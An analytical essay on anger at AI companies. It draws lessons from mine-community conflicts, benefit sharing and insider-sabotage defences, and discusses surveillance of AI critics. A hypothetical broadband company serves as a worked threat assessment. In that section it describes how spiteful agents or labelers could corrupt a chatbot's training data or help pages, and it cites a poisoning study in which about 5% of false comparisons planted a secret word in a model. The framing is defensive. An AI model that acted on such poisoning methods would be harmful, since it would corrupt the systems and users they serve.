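Mining companies have decades of experience building huge projects beside people who may gain little from them. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) draws on 50 serious disputes between mines and local communities and 45 interviews, mostly with people in mining and oil companies. The most common cost was lost production from delay. A mine that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million for every week of delay.

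Someone damaged private property in 17 of the 50 disputes, and protesters blockaded the project in 25. Because Franks and colleagues chose disputes that had dragged on or escalated, these figures don't show how often either happens at an ordinary mine. They are better evidence of the order of events. People usually lodged complaints or went to court before they protested physically, so the companies generally had time to respond. Some ignored the complaints, and some had engineers who dismissed local fears as unscientific.

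The stated complaint was most often about the environment, especially water, but resentment over who received the benefits or over poor consultation was commonly behind it. At Quellaveco in Peru, the mining company Anglo American agreed after long talks to take its water from elsewhere and to restore a river when the mine closed. These changes raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion, an increase much larger than the cost of the talks.

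Tadmor and Henisz's *The costs of conflict* updated this work in August 2026. It examined 28 Peruvian mines on or near Indigenous land and put the total cost of conflict at $31.9 billion. Two-thirds of that is the estimated value of lost production at one mine, Rio Blanco, which has never been built. Only $1.2 billion was directly observable spending, and the median mine lost $37.4 million.

They also found that mines which spent more on consultation and social programmes before any conflict had lower conflict costs afterwards. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and it hardly changed when they left out the most expensive cases. They don't claim that the spending caused the lower costs.

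Their definitions probably exaggerate the link. A clinic built before a protest counts as early engagement, but the same clinic built afterward counts as a cost of conflict. When trouble starts early at a mine, the company has little time for any engagement that would count, and 17 of the 28 mines recorded none. The correlation might well be negative even if clinics did nothing to reduce conflict.

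The individual cases are more persuasive because they show how well-funded efforts went wrong. At La Granja, Rio Tinto spent $57 million on a social fund, resettlement policies and talks with local people. Communities just outside the area the company had chosen to help still protested, and in 2009 Rio Tinto cancelled a demonstration plant at a loss of $25 million. At Pierina, Barrick Gold paid for community programmes and outside human rights assessments, but it broke a promise to supply clean drinking water after a local stream dried up. A violent protest followed in 2012.

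The owners of Rio Blanco reportedly set up "development committees" to recruit villagers against the mine's opponents. More than 90% of voters in three districts then rejected the mine. At another mine, Iscaycruz, the company sent professional negotiators to meetings with villagers, who later said they had felt pressed into signing agreements they didn't understand.

The Pucamarca mine did better, though only after several failures. After a blockade in 2010, its owner hired local people directly and set up a joint committee with community representatives to check that it kept its commitments. Thousands still marched against the mine in 2013. The company then opened permanent information offices and spent more on schools and health, and Tadmor and Henisz found no major conflict after 2013.

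Data center developers have an important advantage over mining companies in disputes because they can often build in another town if one resists, while a mine has to be where the ore is. Residents may be able to stop a data center but still have little power to get a share of its gains, which could explain why so many of them try to block it.

### When sharing the gains fails

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied whether Swiss residents would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents were willing when nobody mentioned money. When the question included compensation, only 24.6% were. The size of the offer made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

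The usual explanation is *crowding out*, in which a payment weakens the motive people already had. Someone who would host the waste as a civic duty sees the payment as an offer to buy her consent, and refuses because the price is too low or because she won't sell it. The findings come from a survey, so they may not predict a real vote. Voters in the canton did reject the project in 1995 and 2002, but many considerations other than money could have decided those votes.

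The finding may apply less to data centers, because payment can crowd out a sense of duty only in people who have one. Half of the Swiss residents apparently felt some obligation to take their country's waste, but few people feel obliged to host a private company's servers, so payment is less likely to put them off. It could be more off-putting to volunteers, such as people who write for free encyclopedias or answer programming questions, because they contribute mainly out of generosity.

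The Niger Delta is a harder case, because the payments went to people who were already blowing up pipelines. Armed groups there accused the Nigerian government and foreign companies of taking the region's oil and leaving the pollution behind. In 2009 the government offered them an amnesty. About 30,000 people eventually enrolled in a programme that provided job training and paid 65,000 naira a month, then worth around $400. Attacks fell sharply and oil production recovered.

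In early 2016 a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, resumed the bombing of pipelines. The government had recently cut the amnesty budget and was trying to arrest a former militant leader. Nigeria's oil output dropped to its lowest level in about two decades. The amnesty payments probably bought peace, but only while they lasted, much as the Nottingham hosiers' better rates had in 1811. The payments also went mainly to people who had fought, while fishing villages with oil in their water had a stronger claim and received much less.

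The effect of ownership might last longer than that of a stipend, because owners have a continuing interest in the project. On the Scottish island of Gigha, the community owns three wind turbines. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen reported in 2010 that Gigha's residents were more positive about wind power than people on the nearby Kintyre peninsula, where outside companies owned the wind farms. But Kintyre's wind farms were also much larger, and the islanders probably already favored wind power when they bought their turbines, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

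Denmark tried to produce the same effect by law, requiring developers from 2009 to offer neighbours at least a fifth of the shares in a new wind farm. Danish researchers later found that this did little for local acceptance and that some residents regarded such schemes as bribery. The country dropped the rule in 2020. Gigha's residents had decided to build their turbines, whereas the Danish neighbours could only buy into a project that someone else had already planned. That suggests control mattered more than the dividend, although two cases aren't enough to establish this. Both cases also concern people's attitudes, so they don't show whether owners commit less sabotage.

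### What AI companies have offered so far

Of the residents' complaints, electricity bills are the easiest to address in a contract. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms requiring large new data centers served by the power company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data center asked for but didn't need. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers and not to ask for local property tax breaks.

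These measures stop the neighbours from losing money but don't give them a share of the gains. Some developers also sign *community benefits agreements*, contracts that may promise local jobs, money for a town fund, or limits on noise and water use. Such a contract is most useful when residents can enforce it themselves, as the broken promise at Pierina shows.

There is no sign yet that benefit-sharing has reduced opposition. Local groups kept multiplying in early 2026, but Microsoft's promise can't have lowered anyone's bill by then, so their growth is little evidence of whether the promise works. Comparing towns with and without agreements would also be misleading, because developers probably offer the best terms where they expect the most opposition, which would make generous agreements appear to cause it.

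Money also leaves many of people's grievances unaddressed. The Soufan Center found in May 2026 that online critics of AI complained about bills, but also about indifferent companies and governments, undemocratic decisions and the concentration of wealth. In Aragon in Spain, where Amazon and Microsoft have built data centers, people directed most of their anger at elected officials rather than the companies, and a company's payments can't resolve anger at politicians for not consulting the public.

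Payments for training data have gone mostly to those with lawyers or large archives. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for its journalism. But Stack Overflow's contributors got no share of the deal that led some of them to deface their answers.

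Paying everyone whose words or pictures helped train a model would be difficult. If a developer divided $1.5 billion among a billion people who had posted something online, each would get $1.50. That won't placate an angry artist, and sending the payment might cost more than the payment itself. For most people whose work is in a training set, being able to refuse its use is probably worth more than a royalty.

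Unions have won workers some control over how companies use their data for AI. American video game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. Companies must now get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of her and tell her how they will use it. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, which gives them a lawful way to withhold their data and so less need to corrupt it. Most data labelers have no contract that gives them these rights.

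Nobody seems to have published a count of sabotage before and after any of these agreements. Sabotage is probably too rare for such a count to show a difference, as with whistleblower laws.

### Blackmail, middlemen and matters of conscience

Paying people who threaten damage may teach others to threaten it. The Niger Delta programme, for example, gave a monthly income to people who had taken up arms and much less to those who had suffered quietly. A company that raises its offer the week after an arson attack similarly gives people a reason to set another fire.

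A company can largely avoid this by paying everyone in the affected group under a published rule, before any violence occurs. Ohio's electricity terms, for example, protect customers who never went to a meeting as well as those who shouted at one. This approach is expensive because most of the money goes to people who would never have caused trouble. A company might consider that wasteful if it is paying only for security, but not if it believes it owes people the money.

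It would also be a mistake to refuse a reasonable demand because somebody violent shares it. If Indianapolis officials had stopped listening to the neighbourhood group after the shooting there, people who had done nothing wrong would have lost their say because of the gunman.

The second objection is that the money may go to leaders and never reach the people who bear the harm. Militant commanders, the members of Rio Blanco's committees and publishers with large archives were all easier to deal with than thousands of individuals. It helps to pay individuals directly and to let them, not the company, choose their representatives. But somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and wherever a company draws that line, there will be people just outside it, as Rio Tinto discovered.

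Moral and existential objections are the hardest to answer, because people who hold them aren't asking for money. Someone who thinks an AI company is helping to kill civilians may take an offer of money as further proof of its bad character. The Swiss surveys suggest even people who were willing to cooperate can react this way.

Better treatment could still reduce the threat from such people indirectly, by affecting those around them. Lubrano argues that those harmed by new technology deserve a say in how it develops, and that ignoring or repressing them could push some towards extremism. He wants governments and companies to work with peaceful critics and to treat only violent networks as a security problem. His argument is plausible, but he supports it with reasoning and recent cases and doesn't compare places that listened with places that didn't. A committed attacker may care very little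 whether his neighbours got a hearing, but neighbours who got one might be more willing to report him.

### Money, a voice or a halt

Different complaints call for different remedies, and the wrong one can make matters worse.

| Grievance | Money | A voice in decisions | Stopping or changing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docked or unpaid wages | Settles most of it | Needed for appeals against automatic deductions | Unnecessary |
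| Higher bills near a data center | Works if it covers the whole increase | Helps residents to check the figures | Works, but loses any jobs and tax income |
| Creative work used without permission | Helps some authors and artists | The right to refuse may matter more | Can keep work out of future models |
| A job lost to AI | Helps for a time, but may not replace status | Can influence how and when a company uses AI | One company's halt may not save the job |
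| A secret or rushed decision | May look like a bribe | Works if the decision is still open | May be the only remedy once trust has gone |
| Surveillance or military use | Irrelevant to most critics | Weak unless it includes the power to say no | Ending the contract meets the demand |
| Fear of human extinction | None | Little, unless it leads to regulation | Only a halt across the industry would do |

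New jobs may reduce the threat of sabotage by laid-off workers more than severance pay, which runs out. The Swing riots support this, since threshing machines seem to have caused less unrest in places near factory jobs.

Giving residents a voice helps only if it can change the result. At Tambo Grande in Peru, where a mine would have displaced nearly half of a town of 16,000, 94% of voters rejected the project in 2002. The government said the referendum had no legal force and told people to take part in its review process. Residents responded with marches, strikes and blockades of the review meetings. Officials who hold a hearing on a data center after signing the contract should expect a similar reaction, because residents will have learned that their neighbors object too and that officials never intended to listen.

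Stopping a project is the only answer to some of these complaints, and companies and governments sometimes do it. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services, and dozens of cities have dropped their Flock cameras. But the people who lose out, such as a union that expected construction jobs or a police chief who believes the cameras catch thieves, may then feel that the process was unfair. Most people will accept losing a vote they consider honest, which is a good reason to settle who decides before the outcome is known.

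## How can organisations defend themselves without deepening the grievance?

The best first defence against an aggrieved saboteur is usually to limit how much damage any one person can do. Such limits apply to everyone, so they don't single anyone out as a suspect. Watching people for signs of anger may catch an attacker early, but it is riskier because it gives people who meant no harm a new grievance.

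### A threat assessment for a company replacing its support staff

In an ordinary threat assessment, an organisation identifies what it wants to protect and then considers who might attack it. To include aggrieved people, it also has to list the groups its AI affects. For each group, it needs to know what the complaint is, what its members have access to, where they can take the complaint now, and which coming events could make them angrier.

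A hypothetical broadband company plans to replace 240 of its 600 support agents with a chatbot over nine months. All 600 correct the chatbot's draft replies, so the people who are leaving are training their replacement. The company is also negotiating to sell recordings of the agents' calls to an AI developer.

| Group | Complaint | What they can reach | Where they can complain now | Next trigger |
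|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 agents losing their jobs | Training their replacement | Draft replies, customer accounts, help pages | A manager who can't change the plan | The day they learn who is leaving |
| 360 agents who stay | Harder calls, fear of being next | The same, for longer | An annual staff survey | The sale of the recordings |
| 4 engineers | Long hours, blame for the cuts | The live system and its backups | The head of engineering | A reorganisation |
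| 30 contract labelers | Low pay, rejected work | Ratings that train the next version | Nobody at the company | A change of contractor |
| Customers | Wrong bills, no human to talk to | Feedback buttons, public reviews | A complaints line that the chatbot answers | A price rise |
| Contract guards | Low pay | The building | Their own employer | Pay talks |

The departing agents are probably the angriest, but the four engineers could do far more damage, even over a much milder complaint. The company should therefore assess anger and access separately.

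If each agent corrects 40 drafts a day, thirty agents could corrupt 1,200 of the 24,000 total, or 5%. That is about the share of false comparisons that corrupted a chatbot in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but those comparisons all taught the model the same secret word. Thirty agents who each approved bad answers out of spite would mostly add noise. One agent who rewrote a help page might be a bigger problem, because the chatbot looks those pages up and could repeat the error to customers the same day.

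Some of the risk comes from timing. If the company sells the recordings in the week it announces who is leaving, agents will learn that it is selling their voices as well as cutting their jobs. The company could easily move one of those dates.

Organisations can easily overlook security guards' grievances because guards are supposed to provide the protection, but a guards' strike, though not sabotage, can leave a building unprotected. Around the start of September 2026, guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over stalled pay talks, Daniel Boguslaw reported in the American Prospect. Their union's president asked who could survive on $22 an hour in San Francisco. Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, though TechRadar had seen no evidence that a strike had taken place.

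The assessment should describe groups and situations without naming individuals. Few aggrieved people commit sabotage, so a list of angry employees would mostly name harmless people, and it would make them angrier if it leaked.

### Limiting what one person can damage

Almost all the attackers in the CERT study of computer sabotage received privileged access when they were hired. Under *least access*, people get only the access their current job requires and lose it when the job changes. For instance, the broadband company's agents could suggest edits to a help page but not publish them. This protects code, customer records and training data from most insiders, though someone must still be able to change each of them.

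For those few people, the company can require *two-person approval*, so a colleague must check a change to the code or a large deletion before it takes effect. This would have made the ByteDance intern's alleged tampering harder, provided the colleague read the code. It works badly when both people share the grievance, or when requests arrive so often that everyone approves them without looking.

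A *change log* records who altered what and when. It helps the company reverse damage from sabotage and can clear innocent colleagues of suspicion, but it doesn't prevent sabotage. The company has to store it where the people it covers can't edit it. A log of labelers' work also lets a developer remove one person's labels if routine label checks turn up a problem.

In one CERT case, the administrator who deleted his employer's software had first got hold of the only backup tapes. Someone other than the administrator should therefore keep the backups, and the company should practise restoring them. For an AI system, the company needs old copies of the training data as well as the model. If someone corrupted the data in March, restoring a model trained on it in May won't remove the fault.

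*Offboarding* means closing a person's accounts and collecting their pass when they leave. One laid-off developer in the CERT study got back in with a former colleague's password, so a company should change shared passwords too. It can do this without humiliating anyone. For example, it might remove an engineer's ability to change the live system just before telling him he has lost his job, then pay his notice in full and give him time to say goodbye.

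These measures mainly cover employees and, to a lesser extent, labelers. A company can apply the same principle to customers by capping how much any one account's ratings affect training. False web pages require data filtering instead, and none of these measures prevents bad reviews.

Buildings need their own protection. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), describes how a man entered Anthropic's lobby on April 15, 2026, by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. A door that admits one person per badge would probably have kept him out without anyone having to guess his intentions.

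Lubrano recommends spare capacity for infrastructure, so that the loss of one site doesn't stop a whole service. Spare capacity could also protect bystanders. He describes sabotage in Grenoble in 2022 that was apparently aimed at two chip companies but cut off power to thousands of people.

### When monitoring backfires

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that monitoring employees can encourage rule-breaking. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. That could just mean employers monitor the places where people misbehave. So the researchers gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated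 more.

Thiel and colleagues think that people who know they are being watched feel less responsible for their own conduct because they see policing it as someone else's job. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. But cheating on a short task is very different from wrecking a model, and when Rudolf Siegel and colleagues pooled many studies in 2022, they found only a weak link between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work.

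Monitoring can also work. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Theft that the software could detect fell by 22%, and sales rose. The software looked for a specific kind of wrongdoing in records the restaurants already kept, which is much less intrusive than reading staff messages for signs of resentment.

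The number of people a company monitors matters a lot. Suppose a company monitors all 10,000 of its employees, one of whom plans sabotage in a given year. If the system catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 innocent people. If just one in 100 of them became angry enough to attack, the system would, on average, create slightly more saboteurs than it caught.

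If the company instead monitored only the 20 people who can delete or copy its most valuable model, it would wrongly flag one of them about every five years at the same error rate. Any of them could do enormous harm, and the company might not otherwise find out in time, so monitoring them is reasonable, especially if it covers what they do to the model and not everything they type. The company should tell them about the monitoring in advance and let them explain anything odd before it punishes them.

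### Does protecting one target endanger another?

Attackers may respond to better security by choosing an easier target, which researchers call the *substitution effect*. Veilleux-Lepage argues that this could happen as technology executives improve their protection (cited in Soufan Center, 2026). In a possible precedent, Luddites killed the mill owner William Horsfall after an attack on William Cartwright's fortified mill failed.

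The best statistical evidence that defending one target can shift attacks to others comes from research on terrorism. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler reported in 1993 that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of diplomats outside them rose.

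Research on ordinary crime is more reassuring. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures, such as better locks and lighting, that made particular places harder to attack. Crime appeared to have moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations, but in about as many it also fell nearby, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended.

Nobody has shown that the substitution effect, in which attackers switch to less protected targets, occurs in attacks over AI, and there have been too few serious ones to test it. Organised militants who see all technology as one system can easily choose another target, while a data labeler angry about one company's unpaid wages has less reason to. Still, a company that hires bodyguards for its chief executive should also consider the safety of other staff, such as receptionists. Threats already extend beyond executives.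 Ellis and colleagues report that in April 2026 a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children.

Someone who is prevented from sabotaging a system can also turn to something less harmful. If a support agent can't publish a false help page and writes a furious review instead, customers still get correct answers. It therefore helps to make complaining easier than doing damage.

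### How governments and AI companies are tracking their critics

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a category of threat. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (May 2026) draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and *fusion centers*, which share intelligence between federal and local agencies. In one report, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that turmoil caused by AI could set off mass protests within five years, and that these could turn into riots and extremist violence, especially in big cities.

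According to WIRED, the bureau's term "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in no public FBI or Homeland Security guide. The bureau also warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the trial of the Zizians' leader. The Zizians are a small group obsessed with the risk from AI, and three of them face murder charges. That group may have been dangerous, but many AI researchers hold milder versions of the same fears, so an analyst who looked for people with those fears would find mostly harmless ones.

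In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the warning with social media posts, starting two days earlier, in which President Trump traced opposition to AI back to China. But the warning doesn't mention any particular protest, so its connection to AI is Klippenstein's inference.

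Companies are also tracking potential threats themselves. On September 9, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was advertising for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats that included terrorism, crime and "activism". Anthropic's advertisement for a more senior job, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has a similar list that adds "insider risk". In a podcast, an Anthropic security manager described getting an hour's warning that organisers had brought a protest forward. Staff then took a visiting executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

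Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime". The term is fair for trying to predict attacks but odd for avoiding a crowd. Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment. In July it had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that the company was already tracking several people involved in incidents it took to the police.

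It is hard to decide when to report a user to the police. Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Citing its own policy, the company wouldn't give police the messages. The man later said he had been "just fucking around", and police neither arrested nor charged him, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). The article also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who says a company could face serious liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He expects companies to report more innocent people as public hatred of the companies grows. Reporting this threat seems reasonable, but the police needed the messages to judge how serious it was.

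AI companies are also preparing for anger on a much larger scale. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in Axios on October 9 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on many scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

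According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. She mentions no plans to compensate victims or hear their complaints. If the companies have none, they are doing more to prepare for the political consequences of public anger than to address its causes.

### Is opposition to AI a security matter?

Security officials can point to real attacks and earlier warnings. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months earlier, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson. He has pleaded not guilty. In April 2026, police in Rome arrested a man for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by the Unabomber. He allegedly ran an Instagram account with over 200,000 followers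 and shared instructions for making weapons. If the allegations are true, waiting for him to act would have been irresponsible.

But a warning is much easier to recognise after an attack. The Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts about data centers in one year, and few if any of the people who wrote them seem to have attacked anything. An agency that investigated every angry post would spend most of its time on people who were only venting.

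Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both warn that treating critics as extremists could make the threat worse. Militants already say technology serves surveillance and control, and Lubrano argues that treating anti-technology feeling as a security threat strengthens the most radical factions. It could also deprive the police of information. In 1812, Nottingham's informers said they would stop helping if their evidence could get a man hanged. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* fear that the new category could lead to surveillance and prosecution of peaceful opponents.

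Neither side has good evidence about the overall effect of monitoring AI's critics, because nobody has compared attacks in places that monitored them with attacks in places that didn't. They agree on more than the dispute suggests, since Lubrano also wants companies to assess threats and protect their leaders and staff.

Most of the remaining disagreement would disappear if security teams investigated conduct rather than opinions. A specific threat, an attempt to buy explosives or a break-in justifies an investigation whatever the person believes, but signing a petition or attending a march doesn't. A company may need to know when a march will pass its building, but it doesn't need to keep files on the people marching. Listing "activism" beside terrorism blurs this distinction, even if the analysts are careful.

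### Notice, explanations and appeals

The invented broadband company could be both fairer and safer if it told the agents about the cuts early. They would have time to find other work, and they wouldn't discover later that the company had tricked them into training their replacement. But early notice also gives an angry agent time to do damage, so the company should back up the help pages and restrict who can publish them before the announcement. The restriction should apply to every agent, including those who are staying.

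The company could then make correcting the chatbot's drafts voluntary and pay extra for it. Some agents would refuse, but the corrections the company received would probably be more reliable.

The person who made the decision should explain it and stay to answer questions, as the company president did at one of the factories Greenberg studied. Customers need an explanation too. If a chatbot refuses a refund, the company should give the reason and name the department responsible. This also helps close Veilleux-Lepage's "accountability gap", in which nobody seems to have made a harmful decision.

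Appeals can reveal faults as well as correct them. Suppose customers appeal against 100 of the chatbot's billing decisions in a week and staff reverse 40, when they normally reverse 10. Something has gone wrong, whether the cause is sabotage, a bad update or a badly written help page, and the company would find out without monitoring anyone. This works only if customers can reach a human with the power to reverse the decision.

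An independent complaint channel would help people whom the company's managers rarely hear from, including contract labelers and guards. Whoever runs it should report to the board, not to the executive in charge of the chatbot, and should be able to pause the rollout. The channel should accept complaints about pay, workload and the chatbot itself, most of which whistleblower law doesn't cover.

A company's internal channels can't do much for people who want the law to restrain AI. Those people have to rely on elections and legislatures, where AI companies often oppose them. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes how OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and to defeat a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports. Companies are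 entitled to oppose bills they think are bad, but if they tell angry people to use the democratic process, they should also say publicly which binding rules they would accept.
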